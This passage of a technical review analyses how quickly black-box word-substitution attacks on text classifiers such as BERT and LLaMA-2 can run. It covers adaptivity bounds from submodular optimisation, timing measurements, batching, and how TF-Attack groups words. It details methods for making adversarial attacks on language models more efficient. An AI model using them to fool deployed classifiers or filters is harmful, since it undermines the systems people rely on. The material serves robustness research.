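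Three groups then independently found much faster algorithms. For any chosen error *ε*, they reach a share of 1 − 1/*e* − *ε* in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The three papers are *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018); *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time* (Ene and Nguyễn, 2018); and *Submodular Maximization with Nearly Optimal Approximation, Adaptivity and Query Complexity* (Fahrbach, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam, 2018).

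The algorithms save rounds by adding items in groups. They draw random groups from the remaining items and test how much each group adds. If a typical group adds enough, they keep a whole group. Otherwise, many items must add little on top of a random group, and the algorithms discard them. Each discarding step removes a fixed share of the remaining items, so the number of these steps grows with log *n*.

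Discarding items this way is safe only if the function has diminishing returns. Suppose two edits do nothing alone but change the label together. A random group will rarely contain both, so the algorithm will probably discard them.

No algorithm can use far fewer rounds on every submodular function. Fahrbach and colleagues cite a proof that guaranteeing any constant share of the best score takes on the order of log *n* / log log *n* rounds. Getting close to 1 − 1/*e* takes more rounds. In *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (2020), Li, Liu and Vondrák proved that the share an algorithm can guarantee in *r* rounds falls short of 1 − 1/*e* by at least an amount on the order of 1/*r*, or log²*n* / *r*³ once *r* exceeds log *n*. They constructed functions whose items are arranged in layers, so that each round of queries can reveal only the next layer.

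The limits differ when the set can be any size and *f* may fall as the set grows. *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) cites a method that comes within *ε* of half the best score in a number of rounds proportional to 1/*ε*, however many items there are. A text attack would be a problem of this kind if each word had only one candidate substitute, the attack could change any number of words, and the victim's score were submodular.

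For some other problems, sending more queries per round gives no benefit. One is non-smooth convex minimisation, which means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function that may have sharp edges. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved that, for up to roughly *n*^(1/3) rounds, an algorithm that sends many queries per round can't guarantee faster progress than one that sends a single query. After *r* rounds, the error in both cases is proportional to 1/√*r*. They credit Nemirovski with a similar result from 1994. Text attacks are a different kind of problem, so this doesn't prove that they have to run in sequence, but a tester can't assume that sending more queries per round will reduce the number of rounds.

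### The bounds for a text of 200 words

A logarithmic number of rounds is fewer than greedy search needs only when *n* is very large, and a text has few words. *The FAST Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (Breuer, Balkanski and Singer, 2019) gives a bound of at most ln(*n*)/*ε*² rounds, with no hidden constants. With *n* = 200 and *ε* = 0.1, this is about 530 rounds, while greedy search needs 10 rounds to change ten words and 200 to change them all. If an attack changes a tenth of the words, the bound is lower than the number of rounds for greedy search only when the text has more than about 9,000 words. The guarantee is also weaker, at 1 − 1/*e* − 1.5*ε*, which is 48% of the best score instead of 63%.

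The group sizes don't suit short texts either. The algorithm by Ene and Nguyễn adds *ε*²*k*/(100 ln *n*) items at a time. For ten changes in a text of 200 words, with *ε* = 0.1, that is about 0.0002 words at a time.

These are worst cases, and Breuer and colleagues needed far fewer rounds in practice. When the task was to choose nodes that cover as much of a 500-node network as possible, their FAST algorithm took 18 rounds, while three earlier algorithms took 66, 540 and 12,806. FAST was also 1.5 to 27 times faster than a parallel version of a quick greedy method in tests that chose between 25 and 25,000 items. But its advantage grew with the number of items, and a typical text attack changes about ten words. The proof for FAST requires *k* to be roughly 2,000 when *ε* is close to 0.1.

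For *n* = 200, the lower bound of log *n* / log log *n* rounds is about 3, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The bound also applies to functions that theorists designed to be hard. It therefore doesn't show that text attacks need many rounds, and an attack such as PWWS, which can run in two, doesn't contradict it.

The bounds also count evaluations of *f* rather than queries to the model. In the version by Lei and colleagues, each evaluation is a search for the best combination of replacements. For ten positions with 20 candidates each, a tester would have to compare 21¹⁰ texts, or nearly 17 trillion, to be certain of a single value of *f*.

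Liu and colleagues use sets of particular replacements, so each evaluation takes one query. However, a bad replacement can then lower *f*, while most of the results assume that *f* never falls. Allowing only one replacement per position is also a more complicated limit than a maximum number of items, and is called a matroid constraint. Liu and colleagues state that greedy search still guarantees 1 − 1/*e* under this constraint, but *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018) gives the guarantee as one half. If each window holds a single word, the convolutional network in Lei and colleagues' theorem does have diminishing returns for sets of replacements, even with several candidates per word. Greedy search then achieves at least half of the largest possible rise in the raw score.

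Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer also describe an algorithm for matroid constraints that gets close to 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible value. Its number of rounds grows as ln(*n*) × ln(*k*/*ε*³)/*ε*³. With *n* = 4,000 candidates, *k* = 10 changes and *ε* = 0.1, that is about 76,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

Some theory about adversarial attacks addresses the total number of queries rather than the number of rounds. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove lower limits on this total for classifiers whose inputs are continuous numbers. On an artificial two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed to attack a nearest-neighbour classifier grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. The attack may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, so the result doesn't establish how many queries could be sent at once.

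No published attack on a text classifier appears to use any of these low-adaptivity algorithms. A tester could borrow a technique from FAST, though without its guarantee. The tester would put the candidate replacements in a random order, build one text with the first replacement, another with the first two, and so on, and send all the texts in a single round. The classifier's answers would show where in the list the edits stop helping, and the attack could adopt all the edits before that point at once.

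## Timing measurements of attacks on large models

An attack's running time depends on the victim and the software around it, as well as on the number of queries and rounds. In *TF-Attack*, Li and colleagues timed the components of BERT-Attack as it attacked two classifiers, one built on BERT and one on LLaMA-2-7B. The components took similar amounts of time on BERT, but on LLaMA more than 80% of the time went to the two stages that query the victim, ranking words by importance and testing substitutes. Their share was even larger for texts on which the attack succeeded.

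The same paper gives average times for complete attacks on IMDB reviews. One of these attacks, SDM-Attack, uses reinforcement learning to choose the order in which it attacks words.

| Attack | Seconds per review, BERT | Seconds per review, LLaMA-2-7B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 32 | 1,034 | 32 |
| BERT-Attack | 29 | 1,126 | 39 |
| SDM-Attack | 21 | 983 | 47 |

On LLaMA, each attack takes 16 to 19 minutes per review. Attacking 1,000 reviews one after another would take 11 to 13 days, compared with six to nine hours on BERT.

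### Why the balance shifts with model size

Larger victim models don't seem to need more queries. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, a greedy attack with a deletion ranking averaged 425 queries per successful attack on IMDB against DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and 430 against Llama 3. The averages for four other victims ranged from 303 to 593. Attacks on large models are slow because each query takes longer. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a model with sixty times as many parameters does about sixty times as much computation per token.

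The rest of the work, such as finding synonyms and checking grammar, doesn't depend on the size of the victim. On BERT, it must have taken less than 29 seconds per review, because the whole of BERT-Attack took 29 seconds. If it took no longer on LLaMA, it made up less than 3% of the 1,126 seconds there. The figure of "over 80%" is therefore probably an understatement, unless the attack had to try many more words on LLaMA. A faster similarity check can save a noticeable amount of time on BERT, but on LLaMA it would save at most half a minute out of nearly 19 minutes.

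The profile doesn't measure how much time the attack spends waiting for earlier answers. Li and colleagues describe the 80% as time spent on "sequential word-by-word operations", but it includes the ranking, whose queries don't depend on each other. The ranking takes one query per word, and the IMDB reviews averaged 215 words, so it accounted for nearly half of BERT-Attack's 454 queries per review against BERT. If the proportion is similar on LLaMA, the tester could send nearly half of the queries in a single round.

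### Growth with text length

In *TF-Attack*, Li and colleagues compared IMDB reviews of different lengths and found that BERT-Attack's running time was "exploding" as the reviews became longer. The time should rise steeply, because a longer text needs more queries and each query is also longer. With 454 queries on a review of 215 words, the victim model processes nearly 98,000 words in total. If the number of queries per word stays the same, a review of 430 words needs 908 queries and the victim processes about 390,000 words, four times as many. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which limits the computation for a single query, while LLaMA-2 can process much longer texts in full.

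This growth also affects average attack times. If the time is proportional to the square of the length, attacking one review of 100 words and one of 330 takes about 29% longer than attacking two of 215 words. A tester therefore can't work out the time for a typical review from the average time alone.

### What the other components cost

Some attacks do part of the search for candidates in advance. According to TextFooler's instructions, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, users should compute the similarity between pairs of words before running any attacks. The program then only has to look up each word's neighbours.

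BERT-Attack gets most of its candidates from one pass through its own copy of BERT. Words that BERT splits into several pieces need extra passes, because the attack combines candidates for the pieces and uses BERT to estimate which combinations are plausible. In the original paper by Li and colleagues, including these words raised the time per IMDB review from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds. BAE, a closely related attack, masks a word before using BERT to predict replacements, so it needs a new pass for every word it tries to change.

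Filtering candidates can take longer than generating them because the filters check many altered texts. OpenAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, includes a version of BAE that runs a part-of-speech tagger on each candidate, then a sentence encoder on those that pass. Candidates that fail either check never reach the victim model, so an attack with strict filters can make few queries and still be slow.

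Some attacks also train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the victim's score for texts the attack hasn't tried yet. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) uses one to choose which texts to send next. Its attack averaged 486 queries on Yelp reviews, compared with 1,036 for PWWS, with BERT as the victim and the same source of synonyms. But the program has to refit the surrogate as new answers arrive, and the time for one refit grows with the cube of the number of answers. A refit with 400 answers takes 64 times as much computation as one with 100.

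To reduce the time spent on the surrogate, Lee and colleagues divide the text into blocks and fit the surrogate to a small, varied selection of earlier answers from one block at a time. In tests on two Yelp reviews, of 641 and 40 words, these changes made the attack considerably faster, and the benefit grew with the number of queries. In a separate test against XLNet-large, a larger model from BERT's generation, their attack also found successful texts in less time than PWWS. Making fewer queries evidently saved more time than the surrogate took.

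### Delay from the algorithm and delay from the code

Measuring an attack's total time can't show how much of the waiting the algorithm requires and how much the code adds, but reading the code shows which queries the program sends together.

OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack sends the ranking queries to the victim model as a single list, then sends the candidates one at a time and stops at the first that changes the label. The pseudocode in the BERT-Attack paper has the same candidate loop. OpenAttack's developers adapted their BAE program from the released BERT-Attack code, and it also sends the ranking queries as a list and the candidates singly, so the released code probably does too.

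The published averages for IMDB show roughly how much waiting this adds. Of the 454 queries, about 240 are for the original text and the candidates, so the program calls the victim about 240 times in a row, plus one call for the ranking. BERT-Attack changes 4.4% of the words, or nine to ten per review, so the algorithm requires only about eleven rounds. The other 230 or so waits result from how the code is written. Removing them would cut the number of calls about twentyfold but speed up the attack by less, because a call with many texts takes longer than a call with one.

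The other models can cause unnecessary waits too. OpenAttack's version of BAE tags the text before and after each swap, although the tags for the text before the swap are the same every time. It also runs BERT separately for each word it tries to change. Because it always masks words in the original text, it could batch all of these passes before the search begins.

TextAttack groups both ranking queries and candidates into batches of up to 32, including in its version of TextFooler. However, the model wrapper, which connects the victim to TextAttack by taking a list of texts and returning their scores, can undo this batching. PyABSA, a sentiment analysis library, provides a wrapper that runs the model on one text at a time. A batch of 32 then becomes 32 separate runs, although the query count stays the same.

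Two implementations of the same attack can also do different amounts of computation. TextAttack's documentation calls its version of BERT-Attack "super slow" and suggests trying fewer candidates per word. That version includes a sentence encoder, whereas the original paper attributes BERT-Attack's speed partly to not using one during the search.

### When the number of queries predicts the time

The original BERT-Attack paper reports both queries and running times for IMDB, so it is possible to calculate the time per query.

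| Attack | Queries per review | Seconds per review | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 454 | 16.0 | 35 |
| TextFooler | 1,134 | 42.4 | 37 |
| Genetic attack | 6,493 | 2,582 | 398 |

TextFooler made 2.5 times as many queries as BERT-Attack and took 2.65 times as long, so the query count predicts the time well for these two attacks. The genetic attack took more than ten times as long per query. It uses a language model to score the altered text each time it tries a replacement, and the query count doesn't include this work.

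The later measurements in *TF-Attack* don't follow the same pattern. TextFooler took only 10% longer than BERT-Attack on BERT, and 8% less time on LLaMA. If the two attacks made about as many queries as in the earlier test, TextFooler made 2.5 times as many as BERT-Attack on LLaMA and still finished sooner. Filters and candidate generators can't explain this, because nearly all of the time on LLaMA is spent running the victim model. Batching may explain it. Li and colleagues used the official BERT-Attack code along with TextAttack, so TextFooler may have sent candidates to the victim in batches while BERT-Attack sent them one at a time. The two attacks may also have needed different numbers of queries on LLaMA than on BERT, but the paper gives no query counts for these runs.

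Query counts are a fair substitute for running time when the attacks target the same victim model, use similar texts, send their queries in batches of similar size, and spend little time on other models. When the victim is large, the time spent on other models matters less, but batching still matters.

### Missing details in the TF-Attack measurements

*TF-Attack* gives average running times without stating the GPU, batch size or any measure of variation alongside them. Without the GPU and batch size, other researchers can't tell whether 1,126 seconds is typical of a seven-billion-parameter model or due to a slow setup. They would also need a measure of variation to tell whether the differences between the three older attacks on LLaMA, which are at most 15%, would persist in a second run. A few very long reviews could account for these differences if the attacks didn't all run on the same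 texts.

Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Another table lists the time cost of BERT-Attack on the LLaMA classifier as 11.1, without a unit. The success rate in that row matches the one reported for IMDB, but the IMDB time of 1,126 seconds is 18.8 minutes, so 11.1 fits neither seconds nor minutes. The introduction says that an attack on LLaMA takes 30 times as long as "standard inference". If that means a single query, the query would have taken about 38 seconds, far too long for classifying one review.

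Although the table gives no units, the ratios between its times may still be informative. When BERT-Attack tried the words in random order instead of ranking them, its running time rose from 11.1 to 27.6. The random version saves one query per word at the start, but it evidently loses much more time on words that don't matter. It also succeeded less often, on 75.3% of texts instead of 84.2%, and changed nearly twice as many words.

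### Timings on newer victims

A rough figure from 2025 suggests that attacks on large models can be much faster. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* reports that each combination of attack, test set and victim model took "roughly 30 minutes". The experiments ran on a mix of Nvidia V100, A100, A10 and A30 GPUs. Each combination covered 1,000 texts, so the average was about 1.8 seconds per text. This is about 600 times faster than BERT-Attack on LLaMA in *TF-Attack*, although the number of queries was probably similar.

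The true difference is probably smaller. The 30 minutes cover victims from DistilBERT to Llama 3 and texts from one sentence to several paragraphs, and the runs with Llama 3 on IMDB presumably took longer than average. The runs may also have used several GPUs, and the attack used WordNet synonyms, which take little time to find. But even if Llama 3 took ten times as long as the average, its attacks would still have been about 60 times faster than those in *TF-Attack*. The algorithm alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, since both attacks rank the words first and then replace them one by one.

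*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports average times of 0.15 to 3.36 seconds per question for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and other recent models. The tasks are maths problems and questions about facts, texts and films, so the results aren't directly comparable with attacks on classifiers. The search is also very different. It uses BERT to suggest replacements, adjusts its choices until the altered question is similar enough to the original, and sends the victim only the finished question.

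A larger victim model needn't make the search much slower, because the search doesn't wait for the victim's output. On the GSM8K maths problems, Zhang and colleagues report average times of 0.85 seconds for Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, 1.24 seconds for Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and 3.35 seconds for Phi-3.5 with 3.8 billion. These times don't indicate how long a score-based attack on the same models would take, because it would have to query the victim hundreds of times per text.

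## Experiments that replace groups of words at once

In most rounds, a greedy attack changes one word and waits for the victim's answers before changing the next. Changing several words at once can avoid many of these waits, but the attack learns less about each word. Li and colleagues used TF-Attack ("transferable and fast") to test this approach on a large language model.

### How TF-Attack sorts and replaces words

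TF-Attack prompts an outside model, ChatGPT, to sort the words of a text into five levels by how strongly they influence its sentiment, instead of querying the victim to find out which words matter. One of the prompts names the levels "Very High, High, Moderate, Low, Very Low". The prompt includes five worked examples in the few-shot version of the attack and none in the zero-shot version. Li and colleagues call these categories importance levels, to distinguish them from the importance scores that BERT-Attack gets by masking each word.

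The attack orders the levels but not the words within each level. It replaces words from one level together and sends the resulting text to the victim model. It keeps the substitutions if the result passes a threshold, and continues until the label changes or it reaches a limit, such as 40% of the words. It considers more candidates for words in higher levels because changing them is more likely to affect the label.

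The published pseudocode also contains a policy, a learned rule for choosing substitutions, which the attack updates based on the victim model's answers. It is unclear how much of the search this policy controls and whether the published times include training it.

Li and colleagues gave up importance scores because the ranking takes time and because the scores looked different on a large model. When they masked the words of the same sentence one by one, a few words stood out clearly on BERT, while on LLaMA-2-7B all the scores were close together. If the scores barely differ, their exact order may mean little, and a rough sorting might do as well. Zhan and colleagues' finding that words mostly trade places with others of similar importance also suggests this. But the scores on LLaMA still contain useful information, since BERT-Attack succeeded more often and finished much sooner when it followed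 them than when it took the words in random order.

### Queries and rounds for a short sentence

In the sentence "The charming cast and witty script make this a delightful film", an outside model might put "charming", "witty" and "delightful" in the top level, "cast", "script" and "film" in the second, and the remaining words lower down. Suppose each top-level word has ten candidates and the label changes only when all three words change.

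| Step | One word at a time | By level |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1 query | 1 query |
| Ranking | 11 queries | 1 call to the outside model |
| Replacing three words | 30 queries in 3 rounds | 10 queries in 1 round |
| Total for the victim | 42 queries in 4 rounds | 11 queries in 1 round |

Each of the ten combined texts in the last column changes all three words, and together they use every candidate once. But they are only ten of the 1,000 possible combinations. If none changes the label, the attack needs another round, so the example shows the most that grouping can save.

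A combined text also gives a single score for all its changes. Suppose the score for "positive" starts at 0.98. Replacing "charming" alone would lower it to 0.70, and replacing "witty" alone would raise it to 0.99. Replacing both might give 0.74. The attack would keep both replacements because the score fell sharply, even though the second made the attack harder and changed a word unnecessarily. Testing each replacement separately would reveal this, but would require the queries that combining them was meant to avoid.

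Grouping can also help when replacements interact. If two replacements have no effect alone but change the label together, a greedy attack may reject each in turn, while a grouped attack finds them if it happens to try both at once.

Published examples of edits that work only in combination don't always show that the edits strengthen one another. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) describes a text in which removing a phrase, inserting a false fact and modifying another phrase lowered the classifier's confidence by 27.3%, 17.5% and 10.1% respectively. No single edit changed the label, but all three together did. If these figures are percentage points, they add up to 54.9, enough to bring a nearly certain prediction below one half without any of the edits strengthening the others. Even when the effects of edits simply add up, an attack has to make several edits before the label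 changes, and it can save rounds by making them together.

### What the ablation separates

Li and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or exchanges one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. They tested BERT-Attack and TF-Attack on the LLaMA classifier with three ways of ordering the words. They reported the times without a unit, and the success rates suggest that the texts were IMDB reviews.

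| Attack | Order of words | Time | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | importance scores | 11.1 | 84.2% | 9.9% |
| TF-Attack | importance scores | 10.4 | 86.3% | 10.4% |
| BERT-Attack | importance levels | 3.3 | 86.9% | 9.2% |
| TF-Attack | importance levels | 2.7 | 87.7% | 9.9% |
| BERT-Attack | random | 27.6 | 75.3% | 18.4% |
| TF-Attack | random | 25.9 | 77.8% | 17.4% |

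The importance levels account for most of the gain in speed. Switching BERT-Attack from scores to levels made it 3.4 times as fast, while replacing BERT-Attack with TF-Attack but keeping the scores cut the running time by only 6%. The success rate also rose by 2.7 percentage points with the levels, although this difference could be partly due to chance if each attack ran on about 1,000 texts.

However, switching to levels changes three things at once. The outside model replaces the ranking queries, the attack replaces words in groups, and words in the lower levels get fewer candidates. On IMDB, ranking made up nearly half of BERT-Attack's queries against BERT. If the same was true here and every query took equally long, removing the ranking would have cut the time from 11.1 to about 5.9, and the other two changes would have cut it to 3.3. The outside model would then have saved more time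 than grouping.

Ranking may have taken a smaller share of the time than of the queries, because the released BERT-Attack code probably sends the ranking queries in batches and the candidates one by one. If ranking took less than about 35% of the time, most of the saving came from grouping and the shorter candidate lists. Two more experiments would settle this. One would use the outside model's order but replace one word at a time, and the other would sort the victim's own scores into five levels and replace words in groups.

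### Nine times faster, or twenty

The abstract of the TF-Attack paper describes the attack as "up to 20 times faster" than earlier ones, and The Stack, a technology news site, repeated the figure. The speed-up in average time on IMDB reviews is smaller.

| Attack | Seconds per review, LLaMA-2-7B | Seconds per review, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1,034 | 32 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,126 | 29 |
| SDM-Attack | 983 | 21 |
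| TF-Attack | 123 | 14 |

On LLaMA, TF-Attack was 9.2 times as fast as BERT-Attack and 8 times as fast as SDM-Attack, the quickest of the older attacks. On BERT, it was only 2.1 and 1.5 times as fast. The figure of 20 may refer to the longest reviews, since BERT-Attack's time grows steeply with length. Attacking 1,000 reviews one after another on LLaMA would take about 34 hours with TF-Attack, instead of 13 days with BERT-Attack.

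The speedup was lower still in the ablation, where TF-Attack with levels was 4.1 times as fast as BERT-Attack with scores, although this appears to be the same comparison on the same victim. The unit should not affect the ratio. The two experiments may have used different texts or settings, so a range of four to nine times is a fairer summary than either number.

The extra time each attack takes on LLaMA gives a rough idea of how many queries TF-Attack saves. BERT-Attack takes 1,097 seconds longer on LLaMA than on BERT, and TF-Attack takes 109 seconds longer. If each attack makes about the same number of queries on both victims, these increases come entirely from the slower queries, and TF-Attack needs about a tenth as much of the victim's time as BERT-Attack. If a query to LLaMA also takes sixty times as long as one to BERT, in line with their sizes, TF-Attack spends only about 2 of its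 14 seconds on BERT waiting for the victim, so grouping can save little more time there.

A tenth of BERT-Attack's 454 queries would be about 45 per review. That is far more than one for each of the five levels, so the attack evidently tries many combined texts. The paper doesn't give a query count or a number of rounds that would confirm the estimate.

Batching might provide part of the speed-up without grouping words, since a batched version of BERT-Attack would have been faster. But TextFooler, which may have been batched, still took 8.4 times as long as TF-Attack.

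The outside model also adds time, because each text needs at least one call to ChatGPT, and more if the attack combines the answers to several prompts, as its pseudocode suggests. It is unclear whether the published times include these calls. They would add little to 123 seconds, but they could matter on BERT or on a faster setup for a large model. But the levels depend only on the text and the task, so a tester comparing ten victims can sort the words once and reuse the result, whereas importance scores must be measured again for every victim.

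All of these times come from one laboratory and two victim models, only one of which is a large language model. No other group appears to have published a replication of the speed-up.

### Success rates and the quality of the texts

Besides substituting words, the full version of TF-Attack can add typing errors, extra punctuation or a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3", or have ChatGPT paraphrase the sentence. A small network decides the proportions of character, word and sentence edits. Li and colleagues added these "disturbances" mainly to make the altered texts work against other models, but they also make TF-Attack harder to compare with attacks that only swap words.

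The next table gives the success rate against LLaMA and the share of words changed for each of the two versions. MNLI consists of sentence pairs, like SNLI.

| Test set | BERT-Attack | SDM-Attack | TF-Attack, few-shot | TF-Attack with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 84.2%, 9.6% | 86.1%, 8.9% | 86.7%, 7.4% | 87.7%, 9.9% |
| Yelp | 80.5%, 11.5% | 81.1%, 10.7% | 83.7%, 9.0% | 84.5%, 11.9% |
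| AG News | 76.6%, 17.3% | 79.3%, 16.2% | 81.9%, 16.1% | 83.0%, 19.1% |
| MR | 82.8%, 10.2% | 84.0%, 9.9% | 83.1%, 12.4% | 84.0%, 10.4% |
| SNLI | 80.5%, 12.3% | 83.1%, 14.6% | 82.7%, 10.4% | 83.5%, 10.9% |
| MNLI | 75.8%, 8.4% | 79.3%, 10.2% | 78.2%, 7.9% | 79.4%, 8.5% |

Without the disturbances, TF-Attack still beat BERT-Attack on all six test sets, by 0.3 to 5.3 points. It beat SDM-Attack on the three sets with longer texts and did slightly worse on the three with short ones. The disturbances added about one point on every set, so they contribute little to the success rate. BERT-Attack ran faster when it used importance levels, which suggests that the time saving doesn't depend on the disturbances either.

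The reported shares of words changed are less reliable for the full version. In one of the paper's examples, a negative review of 18 words, TF-Attack replaced "enamored" with "charmed" and "insufferable" with "indefensible", misspelled "creation" as "crekation", contracted "can not" and added a handle at the end. The paper reports that 14.6% of the words were changed, but the first three edits alone come to 16.7%. For TextFooler and BERT-Attack, the shares reported for the same review match a simple count of the replaced words. If this example is typical, the figures understate how many words the full version changes.

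Li and colleagues asked ten crowd workers to assess 100 successful examples from IMDB and MR. The workers gave the original IMDB reviews the correct label 88% of the time and the altered ones 79%. For MR, the figures were 93% and 87%. Fluency, rated on a 1-to-5 scale, fell from 4.0 to 3.8 on IMDB and from 4.5 to 4.1 on MR. The accompanying text attributes some of these figures to the other test set. The researchers discarded ratings on which the workers differed widely, which may have removed some of the most ambiguous texts. The drop in correct labels means that some of the apparent successes had changed meaning for human readers too.

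Replacing words in groups doesn't seem to produce clearly worse texts than replacing them one at a time. On MNLI, people agreed with the true label for 91% of TF-Attack's texts, compared with 86% for TextFooler and 82% for BERT-Attack. On SNLI, TF-Attack was slightly lower, at 76%, compared with 77% for TextFooler and 78% for BERT-Attack. People rated TF-Attack's texts the most fluent on both datasets.

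However, all the attacks ran under loose limits. On MR, the average similarity between original and altered texts was between 0.40 and 0.58 for every attack, below the minimum of 0.98 that Morris and colleagues needed before people roughly agreed that the meaning survived. The two measurements may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Under strict limits, most words have few or no candidate replacements, so an attack has fewer combinations to choose from. The experiments don't show how much time an attack would save by replacing words in groups under those limits.

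Li and colleagues also tested whether texts altered to fool one model would fool others. Three other models averaged 68.6% accuracy on texts altered to fool LLaMA, and 78.5% on texts altered to fool a small convolutional network. Most of the altered texts failed against models that the attack hadn't queried, so a tester still needs to send at least some queries to the model being tested.

### Sorting words with open models

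TF-Attack depends on the outside model following an unusual instruction, and in 2024 few models could. Li and colleagues tried five prompts on two versions of Llama 2, and seven of the ten combinations produced no usable levels. With the other three, the attack succeeded on only 11% to 14% of texts. With ChatGPT, it succeeded on 80% to 89%, and with Anthropic's Claude on 71% to 85%. Li and colleagues also report that open models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters couldn't do the sorting. They decided against training a model for the task because that would have required many hand-labelled examples and more computing.

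The wording of the prompt changed the success rate by 9 points with ChatGPT and by 14 with Claude. These differences are larger than TF-Attack's lead over BERT-Attack on any test set, so a tester who uses a different prompt or model may not get the published results.

Newer open models are better at following instructions about single words. Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025), in *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, used six of them, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to supply synonyms for an attack. The researchers gave each model a word and its sentence and asked for a single replacement word, with no explanation or punctuation. The models sometimes returned a wrong synonym or none, but they did well enough for the attack to lower the accuracy of BERT and two similar classifiers.

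Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues scored each model by how often its synonyms changed the label, with a penalty for changing many words. Model size mattered less than might be expected. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 0.107, compared with 0.085 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. But the smaller model's altered texts were less similar to the originals than average, so some of its extra successes may have come from poorer synonyms.

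This is only indirect evidence that current open models could do TF-Attack's sorting. A model finding a synonym outputs one word, but to sort a review it must assign a couple of hundred words to levels without losing or inventing any. The attack by Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues chose which words to replace with separate tools that analyse the victim's behaviour. No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2024 sorting test with a newer open model. The test would be easy to run, since a program can check whether every word appears exactly once.

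### Changing too many words and putting some back

An attack that replaces a whole group of words usually changes more than it needs to, but it can restore some of the original words afterwards. *SEP-Attack* (2026) takes this to an extreme by first replacing every word with its best substitute, which puts the text far beyond the permitted distance from the original. It then tries putting each original word back, restores the one that matters least to the attack, and repeats this until the text is within the limit.

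Restoring words one at a time makes the program wait for each round to finish again. In a text of 200 words with a limit of 20 changes, it has to restore 180 words, comparing 200 texts before the first restoration, 199 before the second, and so on, for a total of 19,890 texts in 180 rounds. This is practical for *SEP-Attack* because it runs the search on the tester's own models and only afterwards tries the result on the victim. If the search queried a large victim model directly, the tester would have to restore words in groups as well, for example by testing all 200 restorations in one round and then making the 180 that weaken the attack least. This would again ignore how the edits affect each other.

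*SCALA* (Sun, Brucker and colleagues, 2025) also combines a stage of synonym replacement with a stage that puts words back, but it uses the victim's scores. It speeds up the search through "tensor-based parallelisation", which processes many altered texts as one block of numbers. On five target models, the attack reduced accuracy more than seven earlier attacks did. This kind of parallelism differs from importance levels because the hardware handles more texts at once, but the algorithm may still have to wait between steps.

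An attack can also choose all the words to change before the search begins. In *Strongly concealed adversarial attack against text classification models with limited queries*, Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate each word's importance from its context and select the words in one go. A trained model then generates the altered text. They report a high success rate and fewer queries on long texts. As in TF-Attack, the selection needs no queries to the victim model, but the tester has to train a model for the attack, whereas TF-Attack prompts an existing one.

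### Finding words that act together

TF-Attack groups words of similar importance, which may not influence each other. Some other attacks look for words that belong together. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that checks whether each word and the next form a phrase with known synonyms. If they do, the attack replaces the phrase as a unit and skips the second word. A phrase such as "high school" then gets a sensible substitute, which separate synonyms for "high" and "school" would rarely produce. Treating two words as a unit also leaves one fewer position to search, but the method can't link words that are far apart.

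*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a hard-label attack that searches for a small "pivot set" of words, which can be anywhere in the text. As long as these words stay in place, the label rarely changes when the program masks others at random. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the set is "hard" and "resist". Neither word is clearly positive, but together they make the sentence positive.

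The program builds the set one word at a time. For each word it could add, it masks random selections of the remaining words and counts how often the label stays the same. It uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Once the label stays the same often enough, the program replaces the words in the set with synonyms.

With a limit of 100 queries per text, the attack by Liang and colleagues succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of MR texts, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven other hard-label attacks. Its lead was smaller against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 32.1% to 30.0%. On Yelp reviews, the two most successful attacks on the same Qwen model worked on only 3.9% and 3.7% of texts.

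One experiment tested whether the pivot set matters by replacing it with a random set of words in attacks on a small recurrent network. The success rate fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. Choosing the right words therefore helps, but the experiment doesn't show that judging them as a group helps. Showing that would require a comparison with words scored one by one using the same number of queries.

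PivotAttack also shows that an attack can account for combinations of words without reducing the number of rounds. After the first estimates, its sampling method tests two competing sets, updates its estimates, and uses them to select the next two. Most of its queries therefore have to wait for earlier answers, even though each one masks many words at once.

The same is true of the hard-label attack by Guo and colleagues. They object to greedy search because it fixes one position after another, which gradually rules out combinations that might have worked better. Their method keeps returning to the positions it has already changed and tries other synonyms there. It uses its counts of successful positions and the new text's quality to decide whether to query the model with that text. The model's answer updates the counts, so the next query isn't certain until the answer arrives. A tester could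 run several such searches on the same text in parallel, but each would use only its own answers unless the program pooled them.

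## Running many queries together

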